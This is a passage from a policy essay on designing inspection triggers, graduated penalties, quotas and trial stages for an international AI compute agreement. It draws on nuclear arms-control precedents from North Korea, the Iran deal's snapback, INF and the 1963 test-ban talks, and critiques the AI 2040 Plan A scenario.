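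The finding never got inspectors into the two waste sites. In October 1994 the United States and North Korea signed an agreement that froze the known plutonium plants but postponed the full check of past production for years. That agreement collapsed in 2002. In January 2003 the board met again because North Korea had interfered with surveillance equipment, and warned of another referral to the Security Council, according to UN News' *IAEA board calls for DPR of Korea to comply with safeguards*. Within days, North Korea announced it was leaving the NPT. It tested a nuclear weapon in October 2006.

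The 1993 finding may have helped bring about the freeze, which kept the known plants shut for about eight years. North Korea might not have negotiated without the pressure that followed the finding. But governments had to decide to apply that pressure, and China's position made sanctions unlikely.

B could announce its withdrawal on the day inspectors arrive, and a three-month notice period would give it time to finish a 60-day run before anyone agreed on a response. The agreement should therefore bind B to any obligation that has already begun until B has met it, even if B withdraws. It should also treat a notice of withdrawal during an open inspection as a refusal.

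### The 24-day procedure in the Iran deal

Negotiators of the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran tried to prevent a repeat of this. The deal limited Iran's nuclear programme in return for relief from sanctions. The other parties were the United States, Britain, France, Germany, Russia, China and the European Union. For suspicious sites that Iran had not declared, it capped the time that an argument over access could take:

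| Step | Time allowed | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| Iran and the IAEA try to agree on access or another way to settle the doubt | 14 days from the request for access | 14 days |
| A joint commission of the parties advises on what Iran must do | 7 days | 21 days |
| Iran carries it out | 3 days | 24 days |

The commission had eight members and five votes were enough, so the United States, the three European states and the European Union could outvote Iran, Russia and China together. This was a vote to approve, but negotiators had counted the likely votes beforehand. After the United States left the deal in 2018, the four remaining Western members needed the support of Iran, Russia or China if the threshold stayed at five. A drafter who sets a threshold as a fixed number should check what happens when a member leaves.

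The well-known 24-day cap also did not cover every delay. Before requesting access, the IAEA had to ask Iran for an explanation, and this stage had no deadline. The IAEA also did not have to use the procedure. In January 2020 it asked to visit two sites under a separate agreement, and Iran did not let inspectors in until August and September. The 24-day period never started in that case, and it does not appear to have started in any other.

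Critics objected in 2015 that 24 days would give Iran time to clean up a site. Supporters replied that traces of uranium are very hard to remove, which is a fair answer for work that involves nuclear material. That answer would not help an AI inspector, because digital records are easy to delete. A 24-day delay would also take up 40% of a 60-day run. If Iran still refused on day 24, the other parties could take the matter through a dispute procedure of up to 35 days and then to the Security Council for 30 more. The whole process could take 89 days, and on that timetable B would have finished its run and had about a month to use the model.

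### How UN sanctions returned in September 2025

The final step in that process was the snapback, which the Security Council set out in Resolution 2231. Any remaining party to the deal could notify the Council of what it believed to be "significant non-performance". If the Council did not vote within 30 days to keep the sanctions relief, all the earlier UN sanctions on Iran returned. Russia or China can normally veto sanctions, but here a veto could only end the relief. Like the rule for cancelling a chemical weapons inspection, the snapback required states that opposed action to win a vote to stop it.

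The United States made the first attempt to use the snapback of UN sanctions on Iran in August 2020, two years after leaving the nuclear deal. Thirteen of the Security Council's 15 members rejected its right to do so, even though Resolution 2231 named the United States as a participant. The Council's president took no action, and almost everyone carried on as if the sanctions had not returned.

The next attempt succeeded. Iran had been exceeding the deal's limits since July 2019, in response to renewed American sanctions. On 12 June 2025 the IAEA's board found Iran in non-compliance with its safeguards agreement, and Israel attacked Iranian nuclear sites the next day. The United States bombed three sites on 22 June, and Iran suspended cooperation with the IAEA in early July.

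Britain, France and Germany notified the Council on 28 August and offered to postpone the sanctions for up to six months if Iran readmitted inspectors, accounted for its enriched uranium and resumed talks with Washington. Iran agreed on new inspection arrangements with the IAEA on 9 September, but the three states considered this insufficient. On 19 September a Council resolution to keep the relief in place failed, with four votes for and nine against. On 26 September Russia and China proposed a six-month extension, which failed by the same margin, and the sanctions returned the following evening.

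Russia and China argued that the three European states had skipped steps in the dispute procedure and had broken the deal themselves, so their notification was void. Iran took the same view, recalled its ambassadors from the three capitals and later abandoned the September arrangements. By contrast, the European Union restored its own sanctions within two days.

States still disagree about whether the sanctions legally exist. According to Anadolu's *Russia, China veto UN Security Council Iran sanctions panel in contentious session*, Russia holds that Resolution 2231 expired on 18 October 2025 and that the Council has finished with the matter. France replies that the snapback had already restored an older resolution, as the UN secretary-general acknowledged, and that this resolution remains in force.

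Russia and China have used this argument to obstruct the work that the sanctions depend on. The snapback revived a committee to oversee the sanctions and a panel of experts to report violations. But the Council can appoint the experts only by consensus, so the panel had no members throughout its first year, according to Nichols (2026), in *Russia, China end mandate for independent monitoring of UN sanctions on Iran*. On 17 September 2026, Russia and China vetoed a resolution to renew the panel's mandate that 11 Council members supported. The two countries also reject the committee's legitimacy and effectively block its work, as Kossaify (2026) reports in *UN sanctions committee paralyzed as nuclear watchdog refers Iran to Security Council*.

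The dispute also delayed other Council business. By August 2026 the Council had gone eight months without agreeing on who would lead its committees that year (Massoud, 2026, *Iran sanctions dispute paralyses UN Security Council in record eight-month deadlock*). The United States has since proposed a new multilateral body to monitor the sanctions. It may resemble the team that a group of states set up after Russia ended UN monitoring of North Korea in 2024, an option mentioned in *Russia and China veto US proposal for UN experts to keep monitoring* (Associated Press, 2026).

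Inspectors have still not returned to the bombed sites. Before the attacks, Iran had 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60%, close to weapons grade, and the IAEA has been unable to verify what happened to it. On 9 September 2026 the board voted 23 to 3 to report Iran to the Security Council. According to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026), the Council is unlikely to act because Russia and China oppose the referral and can veto any new measure. The article also mentions a June 2026 finding of non-compliance that followed from the refusal of access, although other accounts refer only to the June 2025 finding.

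Iran links inspectors' access to a wider settlement. In June 2026, after Washington and Tehran had signed a peace memorandum, the IAEA's director-general announced that inspections would take place. According to Xinhua's *IAEA head says "initial exchange" held with Iran over nuclear inspections* (2026), a senior Iranian diplomat replied that the bombed sites would stay closed until there was a final agreement and an end to all sanctions. Talks were deadlocked in November, and inspectors had visited only the undamaged Bushehr power plant in the previous quarter.

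The table separates the parts of the snapback that took effect by themselves from those that needed somebody's agreement.

| Step | Automatic? | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Declaring that Iran had broken the deal | No, a party had to accuse it | Three states did so six years after Iran first exceeded a limit |
| Return of the UN sanctions | Yes, after 30 days | They returned on 27 September 2025 |
| Acceptance that the sanctions are valid | No | Russia, China and Iran reject them |
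| Appointment of the expert panel | No, it needed consensus | The Council never appointed anyone |
| Renewal of the panel | No, it needed a vote without a veto | Russia and China vetoed it |
| Enforcement | No, each state enforces the sanctions itself | The European Union and others do |
| Return of inspectors | No | Iran keeps them out of the bombed sites |

The snapback worked as intended. Two permanent members of the Security Council opposed the sanctions and could not stop them from returning. But nobody had applied the same design to the panel, the committee or the renewal. An AI agreement should have the monitoring staff in place from the first day. The staff should stay in office until the council agrees on replacements, and their mandate should continue until the council votes to end it.

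The two attempts also had opposite results under the same text, because most members accepted the Europeans' right to make the notification but not the Americans'. Somebody has to rule quickly on whether a consequence has validly begun. In an AI agreement, the secretariat could certify this by checking the deadline and the measurements, and the parties could dispute the decision afterwards.

It is harder to judge whether the snapback made Iran less cooperative, because Iran had already suspended cooperation before the Europeans gave notice, after two countries bombed its nuclear sites. The case is therefore poor evidence of how a state would respond in peacetime, but it suggests that such a large penalty is hard to use. The Europeans waited until seven weeks before their right to use it expired, and they had no smaller step that took effect automatically.

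### Graduated consequences for an AI agreement

A series of smaller consequences would be easier to use, because nobody would have to choose between doing nothing and ending the agreement. It would also be fairer to an honest state that misses the inspection deadline because of a flood or an obstinate security guard. About three false alarms a year are expected under the two-of-three rule. If innocent states miss the deadline after one in 20 of these, an innocent refusal occurs about once every seven years, so the first consequence should be one that such a state can easily survive.

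The next table assumes that B had to admit inspectors on day 3 of a 60-day run. The times are illustrative.

| Time after the missed deadline | Consequence | Who carries it out | Share of the run completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Within 6 hours | All parties learn of the failure | Secretariat | 5% |
| 1 day | B must stop the unexplained jobs, and the site loses its approval for new training runs | B and the secretariat | 7% |
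| 3 days | Deliveries of AI chips and spare parts to the site's operator stop | Other parties | 10% |
| 10 days | The failure becomes a material breach, deliveries to all of B stop, and B loses its vote in the council | Other parties | 22% |
| 30 days | Wider trade and financial measures begin | Other parties | 55% |

Most of these steps do not need B's cooperation. A state that has locked out inspectors may well ignore an order to stop a run too, but it cannot make other countries sell it chips. The schedule's weakness is that B already has the chips for its current run. An export ban mainly makes the next run harder, so a state that needs only one successful run may accept all of these consequences. If B makes its own chips, the ban will hurt it even less.

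Other parties may also fail to act. The agreement can make that less likely by requiring each party to issue chip export licences that last only 30 days and renew when the secretariat certifies that the buyer's sites are open to inspectors. If B refuses access, the licences run out, and a government that wants to keep selling has to publicly decide to break the rule. To meet the three-day deadline in the table, the licences would also need a condition that suspends them as soon as the secretariat reports a failure.

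The list omits one traditional remedy: when one party breaks a treaty, the others often stop observing the same limits. The United States did this when it left the INF Treaty. In an AI agreement, state A would answer state B's suspected secret training run with a run of its own, increasing the danger that both signed the agreement to avoid. Drafters may have to keep the right to withdraw, since few governments would sign without it, but they should not make a matching breach automatic.

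Delay needs a separate rule because B could stall without ever quite refusing. For example, it could hand over its records 20 hours late, or admit inspectors but take a day to find the key to one hall. In 2022, Russia used up most of the available time in a similar way by sending Ukraine a late and empty reply. The clause could add up B's late hours at each site and treat any total above 24 hours in a year as a refusal. It should also define access as entry to the halls named in the notice, with the equipment running, so that admitting inspectors only to the visitors' centre does not count.

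Sometimes B will have a good reason to keep inspectors out, and then even the easy question can become hard. In September 2026, Iran's ambassador to the IAEA said that the strikes had made safe access to the damaged sites physically impossible. In November, the United States, Britain, France and Germany replied that no technical obstacle remained, according to The Jerusalem Post's *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume*. Iran also said that it had no guarantee that the United States would not use inspectors' findings to choose targets for further attacks. This is a serious argument after the attacks of 2025, even though Iran may also be hiding something.

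If a cooling pipe bursts in B's data centre, the clause could give B another 48 hours, provided B lets inspectors watch the exits, keeps the traffic recorder running and lets a safety engineer from the secretariat confirm the danger. Fear of attack is harder to address. A promise by all parties not to attack a site under inspection would help, but the 2025 draft by Scher and colleagues allows military strikes as a last resort. Drafters who keep such a provision should at least exempt any site that inspectors can enter.

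The clause might read:

> A dispute about the trigger does not suspend any obligation. If the state concerned misses a deadline for records, access or a halt, the technical secretariat shall record the failure within six hours and notify all parties. A failure that lasts ten days is a material breach, whether or not prohibited work took place. The consequences in the annex begin at the times stated there and end when the secretariat certifies that the state has met its obligation. The council may postpone or cancel a consequence by a vote of three quarters of all its members. The state concerned shall not vote.

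The consequences should end quickly once B complies. If B lost its chip deliveries for a year after one day's delay, it would have little reason to open the gate on the second day. The council should decide separately on the penalty for any secret run that inspectors find.

### What Plan A provides

The largest recent proposal for an AI agreement has drawn criticism on this point. *AI 2040*, published by AI Futures Project in 2026, is a detailed scenario in which the United States and China delay the creation of superintelligence until 2040. Under its recommended policy, Plan A, governments would register and inspect chip factories and data centres, and rival states could see how each other's companies train their models.

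One objection is that evidence of a violation does not guarantee enforcement. Monitoring may reveal an anomaly, but officials still have to decide whether it is an accounting error or a secret project, and they may prefer the more comfortable answer. Even if they reach the right conclusion, they may not act on it. The years of delay in the INF case and the Security Council's paralysis over Iran support this objection.

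Plan A includes a drastic means of enforcement. Each of the two countries could destroy the other's new AI chips, knowing the other would do the same in return. According to Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*, the chips would eventually carry software that lets either country halt them at any time. There would be no global regulator. As Rodriguez and Cox describe the plan, each country would regulate its own companies while the others checked.

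Plan A, however, provides very little between a complaint and the destruction of the chips. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* makes this its main criticism. It points to an episode in which American regulators consider a Chinese company's new training method dangerous and Chinese regulators disagree. The two presidents bargain and threaten each other until China agrees to a joint ban. The essay argues that an agreement is supposed to narrow such bargaining, and that neither government would put its economy at the other's mercy without knowing how they would settle smaller disputes.

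An author of Plan A replied that the team had debated how much structure to impose and had chosen to let states handle disputes case by case. The author invited better proposals and argued that openness and the threat to the chips would already improve on the present situation. That may be true, but the author concedes that the plan has no set procedure for disputes.

Friedman's *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* goes further, arguing that monitoring can show whether a state has broken an obligation but cannot make the state want to stay in the agreement as technology, leaders and relative power change. Friedman also expects the threat to the chips to be unstable, because a false alarm could lead one side to destroy them, or to strike first for fear of losing its own. Plan A does not claim that it is likely to succeed. Friedman reports that the Plan A team's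 individual estimates were 3 to 15% that the plan would happen, and about 48% that it would collapse or suffer serious damage within ten years.

A trigger clause with graduated consequences would fill part of the gap. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* observes that nuclear deterrence relies on a clear signal, such as radar detecting missiles in flight, whereas governments would depend on experts who disagree with each other to tell them that AI development had become dangerous. A missed inspection deadline is a smaller but clear signal that both governments can see, and the response can be a pause in chip deliveries.

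The ability to halt chips remotely could also make the schedule much stronger. If B ignored the order to stop its unexplained jobs, the secretariat could authorise a halt of those 21,400 chips after a day, when the run was 7% complete. This would stop the current run, which an export ban would not do, and the chips would work again afterwards. But B would have to accept a switch that others control, and A could be tempted to use it for other purposes. B might also find a way to disable the switch, since it physically holds the chips.

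The clause would not have resolved the quarrel over the Chinese company's training method. The two sides disagree about whether the method is safe, and nobody in that story has refused an inspection or hidden anything. In *How to pace the US frontier*, the AI Futures Project proposes handling such questions within the United States by having outside auditors estimate each company's risk, which the government would then regulate. It admits that such estimates are subjective and that a hostile or incompetent government could misuse them. Rival states have no common government to accept or reject the auditors' estimate. A fixed deadline can make both sides produce their evidence, but they would still have to negotiate the answer.

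Friedman suggests starting with narrow obligations, limited inspections and concessions that states can reverse, along with outside dispute settlement and laws that survive a change of leadership. A clause limited to declared data centres would fit that approach. It would require much less of both governments than an agreement that lets each destroy the other's chips. They would also find out early, from a breach as minor as late records, whether the other parties carry out the consequences they have promised.

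## Preventing misuse of the triggers

The consequences for refusal are meant for cases where B is hiding something. But A may abuse the clause, for example to get its people into B's buildings or to stop B's work. B could abuse it too, by setting off so many alarms that nobody takes the next one seriously. Some safeguards against one kind of misuse make another kind easier, so a drafter has to consider the safeguards together.

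### Using inspections to collect secrets

Iraq had suspended its programmes to build weapons of mass destruction by 1996, but it continued to obstruct UN inspectors. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) argues that it did so because the inspections endangered its government. The United States was trying to overthrow Saddam Hussein, and the CIA had infiltrated inspection teams and reportedly used their visits to coordinate with people plotting a coup. The inspectors also had to enter Saddam's palaces and question the security office that had concealed the weapons programmes, which was also responsible for guarding him. Senior American officials took the obstruction as evidence that Iraq still had weapons, and the United States invaded in 2003.

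Coe and Vaynman use a model of two states to explain why such cases are common. The monitoring state needs enough access to catch cheating. With too much access, it learns so much about the other state's weaknesses that it would gain more by attacking or building up its own forces than by keeping the agreement. An agreement is therefore possible only if

openness needed to deter cheating ≤ openness the inspected state can safely allow.

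Some agreement would always be possible, however strong the temptation to cheat, if inspections revealed only whether a state was complying. The tradeoff between detecting cheating and protecting other secrets is worst when the forbidden activity looks like a permitted one and shares a building with those secrets. Both are true of a data centre whose chips serve customers, researchers and the armed forces. The historical cases in the paper show convincingly that governments worry about this tradeoff, but they show less clearly how much other causes contributed to each failure.

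Automatic triggers could make the problem worse by causing inspections that no state would have dared to request, some of them after false alarms. Coe and Vaynman leave false alarms out of their model, but they note that a high rate of them would make an agreement harder to sustain, because a state could comply and still be punished.

On the other hand, a trigger clause can settle in advance what inspectors will see, which helped in the negotiations over the INF Treaty. The United States first proposed inspections of missile-related sites "anytime, anywhere", then realised it could not accept such inspections at its own sites. It later proposed giving inspectors access to only one production plant, where a sensor would show whether a departing missile was of a banned type without revealing the design of permitted ones. Both sides came to see the risk as tolerable, partly because of these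 limits and partly because Soviet leaders had concluded that their generals were mostly hiding waste and incompetence.

The *INF Treaty Text* (1987) contains an even narrower obligation. Up to six times a year, either side could ask the other to display its long-range mobile missiles at one base. Within six hours, the host had to open the shelter roofs and move the missiles into the open, so that satellites could count them without an inspector having to enter the base.

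A trigger clause will therefore probably ease the tradeoff if false alarms are rare and an annex lists the halls, equipment and questions that inspectors may use. If the clause promises only "access", it will probably make the tradeoff worse. Misuse would show up as questions outside the list, unapproved equipment or repeated alarms at B's most secret site. Managed access limits what inspectors can learn, and B could also keep a copy of everything they record.

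Sending the secretariat's staff instead of A's also helps, but the inspections in Iraq show that a rival can infiltrate an international team. Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, expects AI companies to fear both spies and saboteurs, and recommends developing inspection methods that protect privacy before negotiators need them. States have accepted considerable exposure before. The United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear weapon bases were.

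### Faking an alarm to stop a rival

Party A might tamper with a meter at Party B's site, or cause a real fault there that looks like hidden work. A faked signal is most likely to show up as a disagreement between instruments, because someone who has altered the power readings has not necessarily altered the traffic records or the chips' logs. The secretariat should therefore confirm the signal with a second, independent instrument before it sends inspectors. This check adds no delay if the secretariat does it while Party B is gathering its records.

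Repeated alarms at one site are another warning sign. In the earlier example of 200 sites with one sensor each, a year in which any site had five or more false alarms would occur by chance less than once every 25 years. If a site does have that many, its sensor is probably faulty or somebody is interfering with it, and the secretariat should replace it in either case.

A might fake a reading to halt B's work and gain time. Under the halt clause above, a faked reading alone would not cause a halt, because inspectors must first find that the work they can verify does not account for all the power used. Even a successful fake would gain A little time. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in about six months. A 72-hour halt is less than 2% of that, and A would gain the full 72 hours only if the halt stopped all of the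 leader's important work. A would need about ten such halts to gain a month.

A single halt could still hurt B if it came, for example, just before B released a model. Halts that cluster around releases, or at the site with B's most advanced work, should make the secretariat suspicious. The parties could also require the council's approval for any further halt once halts that ended without a finding against B total ten days in a year.

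Halting both sides automatically would remove A's reason to fake an alarm, but it has the drawback described earlier. A better rule would apply only after the secretariat finds that A interfered with B's instruments. A would then have to idle as many chips as B had lost, for at least as long. This would undo A's gain without giving B a way to stop A at will.

### Staying just below the threshold

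B can also misuse a trigger by staying just below it, for example by drawing 3.9 megawatts for secret work every week when its margin is 4. An honest site's unexplained power should fall below zero about as often as above it, so ten positive weeks in a row would happen by chance in only about one of every 1,000 ten-week periods. Such a run may mean that B is cheating or that the meter reads high, so recalibrating the meter should come first. The cumulative limits and random checks described earlier would help with a persistent excess.

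These measures would help less if B spread the work over many sites. With 100 such sites, B could hide 390 megawatts, enough for nearly 280,000 chips, while keeping every site within its margin. The clause therefore also needs a national limit. Independent errors at different sites partly cancel, as they do over successive weeks, so a national margin of 40 megawatts would give the same false-alarm rate as a 4-megawatt margin at one site, and B could hide only about a tenth as much.

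### The 1963 dispute over inspection quotas

If alarms come too often, whether accidentally or deliberately, inspections turn into harassment and the secretariat stops taking the alarms seriously. The traditional protection is an annual quota of inspections. In the 1963 test-ban talks, the Soviet Union wanted a quota of three and the United States wanted seven.

According to Richards and Zavales (1996), in *Seismological Methods for Monitoring a CTBT*, the West wanted technical criteria to trigger inspections automatically, while the Soviet Union wanted the number of inspections to be based on political considerations. The State Department's *Summary of Print Volume VII* reports that Khrushchev often treated any inspection beyond the third as tantamount to spying.

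By January 1963 the American position combined both ideas in something close to a trigger clause. The State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation, January 16, among Foster, Fedorenko, and Tsarapkin* outlines it. A technical officer would certify a tremor as located and unidentified under agreed criteria. The United States and Britain would choose which certified Soviet tremors to inspect, and Moscow could not object until they had used up the quota. Each inspection could cover 700 to 800 square kilometres, which helps explain the Soviet fear of espionage. Inspectors at a data centre would see far less territory, but that smaller area might contain more secrets for its size.

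The difference between three and seven inspections was significant. American scientists then expected 10 to 15 unidentified tremors a year in the Soviet Union above magnitude 4.75, which they thought equivalent to a test of about 20 kilotons. Suppose there were 12 such tremors, and an inspection always recognised a nuclear test.

| Secret tests among the 12 tremors | Chance that three random inspections include one | Chance that seven do |
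|---|---|---|
| One | 25% | 58% |
| Three | 62% | 95% |

William Foster, the chief American negotiator in the January talks, pointed out that the usable number was even smaller. The United States would have to save one inspection until almost the end of the year, leaving two for the rest of it, presumably because the Soviet Union could otherwise test freely once the quota was gone.

A quota covering several years would reduce this problem. Kennedy and the British prime minister, Harold Macmillan, raised the idea with Khrushchev in an April letter, reproduced in the State Department's *Telegram From the Department of State to the Embassy* (1963). *Proposal To Khrushchev On Nuclear Test Ban*, a newspaper report, put the offer at about 30 inspections over seven years. A state that gets three inspections a year and always keeps one in reserve can freely use 14 of its 21 inspections over seven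 years. If it can draw on all 21 at any time, it needs to hold back only the last one. But it could also use ten in a month, so a pooled quota needs a monthly limit.

Khrushchev withdrew the Soviet offer in July. Richards and Zavales think Congress would not have supported a complete ban even if the two sides had agreed on a quota. There had also been a misunderstanding. Soviet officials believed that an American negotiator had offered two to four inspections in conversations held without an interpreter, but the negotiator said the figure was eight to ten.

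The fear of false alarms behind the American numbers was exaggerated. In 1959 a seismologist told Congress that 100 to 500 earthquakes a year in the Soviet Union and China would be indistinguishable from five-kiloton explosions. By the early 1970s, according to Richards and Zavales, it was clear that the true number was about zero. A fixed quota based on the early estimate would soon have been much too large. In 1960 the United States had suggested a quota of about 30% of unidentified events, which would have shrunk as the instruments improved. However, a percentage does not protect a state from a flood of alarms, because more alarms mean more inspections. A drafter could combine a percentage with a fixed maximum.

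### Quotas that false alarms cannot exhaust

Later treaties between Washington and Moscow set much higher quotas.

| Treaty | Inspections each side could make per year under the quota |
|---|---|
| INF, 1987 | 20 for three years, 15 for the next five, 10 for the last five |
| START I, 1991 | 28 |
| New START, 2010 | 18 |

New START's cut in inspections was smaller than it seems. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Verification of New START* explains that one inspection could gather information that had required two under START I. Inspectors also had fewer sites to visit. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation counted 35 in Russia, compared with 70 in four countries under the earlier treaty. At New START's ratio of inspections to sites, a state with 100 data centres would accept about 51 inspections a year, far more than the cap of 20 in the 2025 draft.

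Under these treaties, each side chose when to use its inspections. By October of New START's second year, the United States had carried out 14 and Russia 12 of the 18 inspections each was allowed, according to *New START Treaty Inspection Activities Treaty Year Two*, so both had some left. The secretariat could not ration inspections this way if every alarm automatically led to one. With one sensor at each of 100 sites and no records check, false alarms would use up a quota of 20 in about 20 weeks, and B could start a 60-day run in week 21 without risking an inspection. Under the two-of-three rule, a state with 100 sites would have only one or two false alarms a year, so the quota should last unless someone sets off alarms on purpose.

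B might use up the inspection quota by staging faults at its own sites. To prevent this, an inspection that finds a fault or omission by B should not count toward the quota. Inspections caused by A's interference or a genuine sensor error should count, since B needs protection from those.

The clause should also keep some risk of inspection after the quota runs out. For example, the secretariat could inspect one in four of the later alarms, chosen at random. A run that set off an alarm every week for eight weeks would still have a 90% chance of at least one inspection, while an innocent state would have to admit only a quarter as many inspections as if every alarm led to one. The duty to provide data is much less of a burden, so it should have no quota.

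### Compensation, penalties and review

A halt caused by a false alarm costs B money even if nobody acted in bad faith. A common fund could compensate B for its idle chips, because the parties all benefit from the trigger and should share the cost of its errors. With the two-of-three rule and a records check, that cost would be about $2.4 million a year by the earlier estimate, a small expense for major powers.

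The fund should pay slightly less than the full cost of the idle chips, and nothing if B caused the alarm or withheld records. Otherwise B could profit by staging faults. The fund should not pay for lost time in a race, because nobody could agree on how much that time was worth. Compensation can therefore make false alarms bearable for a company, but it may not satisfy a government that fears losing its lead.

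Penalties for abuse are harder to design. The chemical treaty lets its council consider charging an accuser for an abusive request, but a sensor trigger has no accuser. The clause should instead penalise deliberate interference with instruments. To deter it,

penalty > gain from the false alarm ÷ probability of being caught.

If A expects the secretariat to catch its tampering one time in five, the penalty must exceed five times the gain to deter it. The agreement could treat tampering as a material breach and require A to pay B's costs and halt more of its own chips than B had lost. Tampering may be difficult to prove because A could act through intermediaries, so penalties are a weaker protection than instruments that are hard to fool all at once. For inspections that a state requests, such as those of undeclared sites, the penalty should cover only knowingly false claims. States already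 hesitate to request inspections, and a fine for honest mistakes would make them more reluctant.

After each use, the secretariat should report to all parties what set off the trigger, whether the records explained it, where inspectors went and what they recorded. The parties could then look for patterns across cases. If A and B each have 100 sites with identical sensors, they should have similar numbers of false alarms. A split of 70 to 34 false alarms in one year would happen by chance in fewer than one year in a thousand, so it would justify checking for faulty equipment or interference.

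The safeguards might read:

> The technical secretariat shall confirm a trigger from two independent instruments before it orders an inspection. Inspectors shall enter only the halls and use only the equipment listed in the annex. Once a state has had 20 inspections in a year, the secretariat shall inspect only one in four of its further alarms, chosen by lot. An inspection that finds a fault or omission by the state concerned does not count toward the 20. If a halt ends without a finding of a breach, the common fund shall pay for the idle chips at the rate in the annex, unless the state concerned caused the alarm. Interference with another party's instruments is a material breach.

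### Whether the leading state would sign

Suppose B's AI companies are six months ahead of A's. A false alarm at B's site then does more harm than one at A's, even though the clause treats both states alike. The halt accounts for less of this harm than what inspectors might learn. If an inspector brought home an idea that saved A a month of research, B would lose as much of its lead as it would from ten full 72-hour halts. A has fewer ideas that B would want to steal. The leader will therefore probably bargain hardest over what inspectors see, and the follower over whether the leader can delay them.

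The leading state may not want any such agreement. Daley argues that a state which expects its lead to bring a lasting, decisive advantage has no incentive to join a monitoring scheme that would warn its rival. Joining makes more sense if neither side can be sure that a lead will last. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that their draft would give up the American lead and could leak sensitive information, but argue that a race to superintelligence is more dangerous.

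A country that is ahead can sign an agreement to keep its lead. In 1958 a panel of American scientists under the physicist Hans Bethe favoured a nuclear test ban partly because further testing by both sides would quickly erode the American lead. When the Soviet Union resumed testing in 1961, its negotiator said that it could not let the United States keep its advantage. A country that is behind in AI could object in the same way to an agreement that held both sides at their current levels, while an agreement that let it catch up would lose the leader's support.

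A trigger clause cannot resolve that conflict, but it can make signing less risky for a leading state that already sees some value in restraint. Such a state could probably agree to provide data and allow limited inspections at declared sites well before it agreed to automatic halts. Baker found that the strongest nuclear verification systems all grew out of weaker ones. For example, the United States and the Soviet Union allowed inspections of their intermediate-range missiles before they allowed inspections of their more important long-range missiles.

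## Testing the clause and revising it

The figures for false alarms at 200 sites rest on assumed error rates, so the parties need a trial to check those rates. They can start with triggers that have no consequences, with the secretariat switching on the instruments and counting the alarms. A government that will not yet accept automatic inspections may still agree to this. The parties can then add the obligations one at a time, beginning with the least demanding.

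### A trial in six stages

The lengths and limits here are illustrative.

| Stage | Months | What happens | What should stop the process |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 1–3 | The parties count chips, calibrate meters and record the permitted work | Chip counts do not match delivery records, or meters at one site disagree by more than the margin |
| Silent running | 4–9 | The secretariat logs alarms and traces their causes, and testers stage secret training runs | Two sensors raise a false alarm together five or more times, or the sensors miss too many staged runs |
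| Rehearsal | 10 | Inspectors visit one site in each state after a staged alarm | They get in late, cannot find the staged job, or learn something outside the agreed list |
| Data | 11–16 | An alarm obliges a state to hand over records | Records arrive late, leak, or leave more than a tenth of the false alarms unexplained |
| Inspections | 17–28 | Unexplained alarms lead to inspections, and drills continue | A state refuses access, or inspectors repeatedly miss the deadline in drills |
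| Halts | From 29 | The full clause applies | A halt stops work outside its scope, or a site cannot restart its saved jobs |

Stopping here means going back to fix the fault, then repeating the stage.

The limit of five comes from the two-of-three rule. Over six months, 200 honest sites should produce about 1.6 double alarms if the sensors fail independently, but about 6.5 if a tenth of each sensor's false alarms have a common cause. The count would reach five about 2% of the time with independent sensors and 77% of the time with the shared fault. With a full year of counting and a limit of eight, the test would detect the shared fault 94% of the time. The data obligation is mild enough to start after six months, while the count continues. Inspections would begin only after the secretariat had observed the sensors for a full year, including a summer.

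The parties can measure the detection probability with staged runs. If the sensors catch all of 29 staged runs, the parties can be 95% confident that they detect at least 90% of runs of that kind. If the sensors miss one, the test needs 46 runs in total to give the same confidence.

B could distort the trial by running its cooling erratically, so that its readings look noisy and the secretariat sets a wider margin. The secretariat should compare B's readings with those from similar sites and recalculate the margin later. B could also fail a test on purpose to delay the next stage, so that stage should start on its scheduled date unless the secretariat certifies one of the listed stopping results.

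The parties should agree on those results before they see any data. Daley describes how opponents of a nuclear test ban argued that a cheat could muffle an explosion in a large underground cavity. This was possible, but its practical value depended on uncertain assumptions about geology and construction, and opponents chose the assumptions most favourable to a cheat. A similar argument could defeat a compute agreement if every evasion method that testers invent is treated as proof that monitoring cannot work. Daley recommends that testers agree beforehand on what kind of evader they are simulating, disclose their funding, have others replicate the results and publish the uncertainty, while keeping the most useful evasion methods secret.

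### Twenty years of seismic tests

Seismologists did much of this work before the test-ban treaty existed. In 1976 the disarmament conference in Geneva set up the Group of Scientific Experts, which included scientists from both sides of the Cold War. The group had to design and test a system for exchanging seismic data. It did not have to decide whether the system was good enough for a ban, so it could keep working when governments had no interest in negotiating one.

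| Test | What the group tried | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| October–December 1984 | 37 countries exchanged short summaries of their readings, such as the arrival times of waves | The group moved on to exchanging full recordings |
| April–June 1991 | 34 countries sent recordings to four experimental data centres | The four centres had to reconcile their results, so the group redesigned the system around one |
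| From January 1995 | Stations sent data to a single centre near Washington | The centre became the prototype for the treaty's data centre in Vienna |

The treaty opened for signature in September 1996. The most useful result was probably that the four-centre design failed, because it would have been much harder to change once a treaty had required it. An AI secretariat could make the same mistake by letting each state process its own sensor data.

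Because the treaty is not in force, its network has since had an unusually long silent run, with stations sending data to member states with no obligations attached. Governments can therefore judge the network by its record. In 2006, 22 seismic stations detected North Korea's first nuclear test, even though the network was incomplete and the yield was below one kiloton. In 2009, 61 stations detected the second test, partly because the explosion was larger.

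Daley considers the group a good precedent for testing before governments agree, but thinks it worked too slowly. Daley wants short cycles that agencies, laboratories, chip makers and cloud companies could begin separately in each country. The trial above would take 28 months to reach the first halts, which is already long for AI, since a state could complete fourteen 60-day runs in that time. If the risk seems urgent, the parties could shorten the inspection stage first, because it produces little information on its own. With the two-of-three rule and a records check, there would be only about one inspection of an innocent site every six years across the whole agreement, so a year of live operation might not include any.

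### Rehearsing inspections

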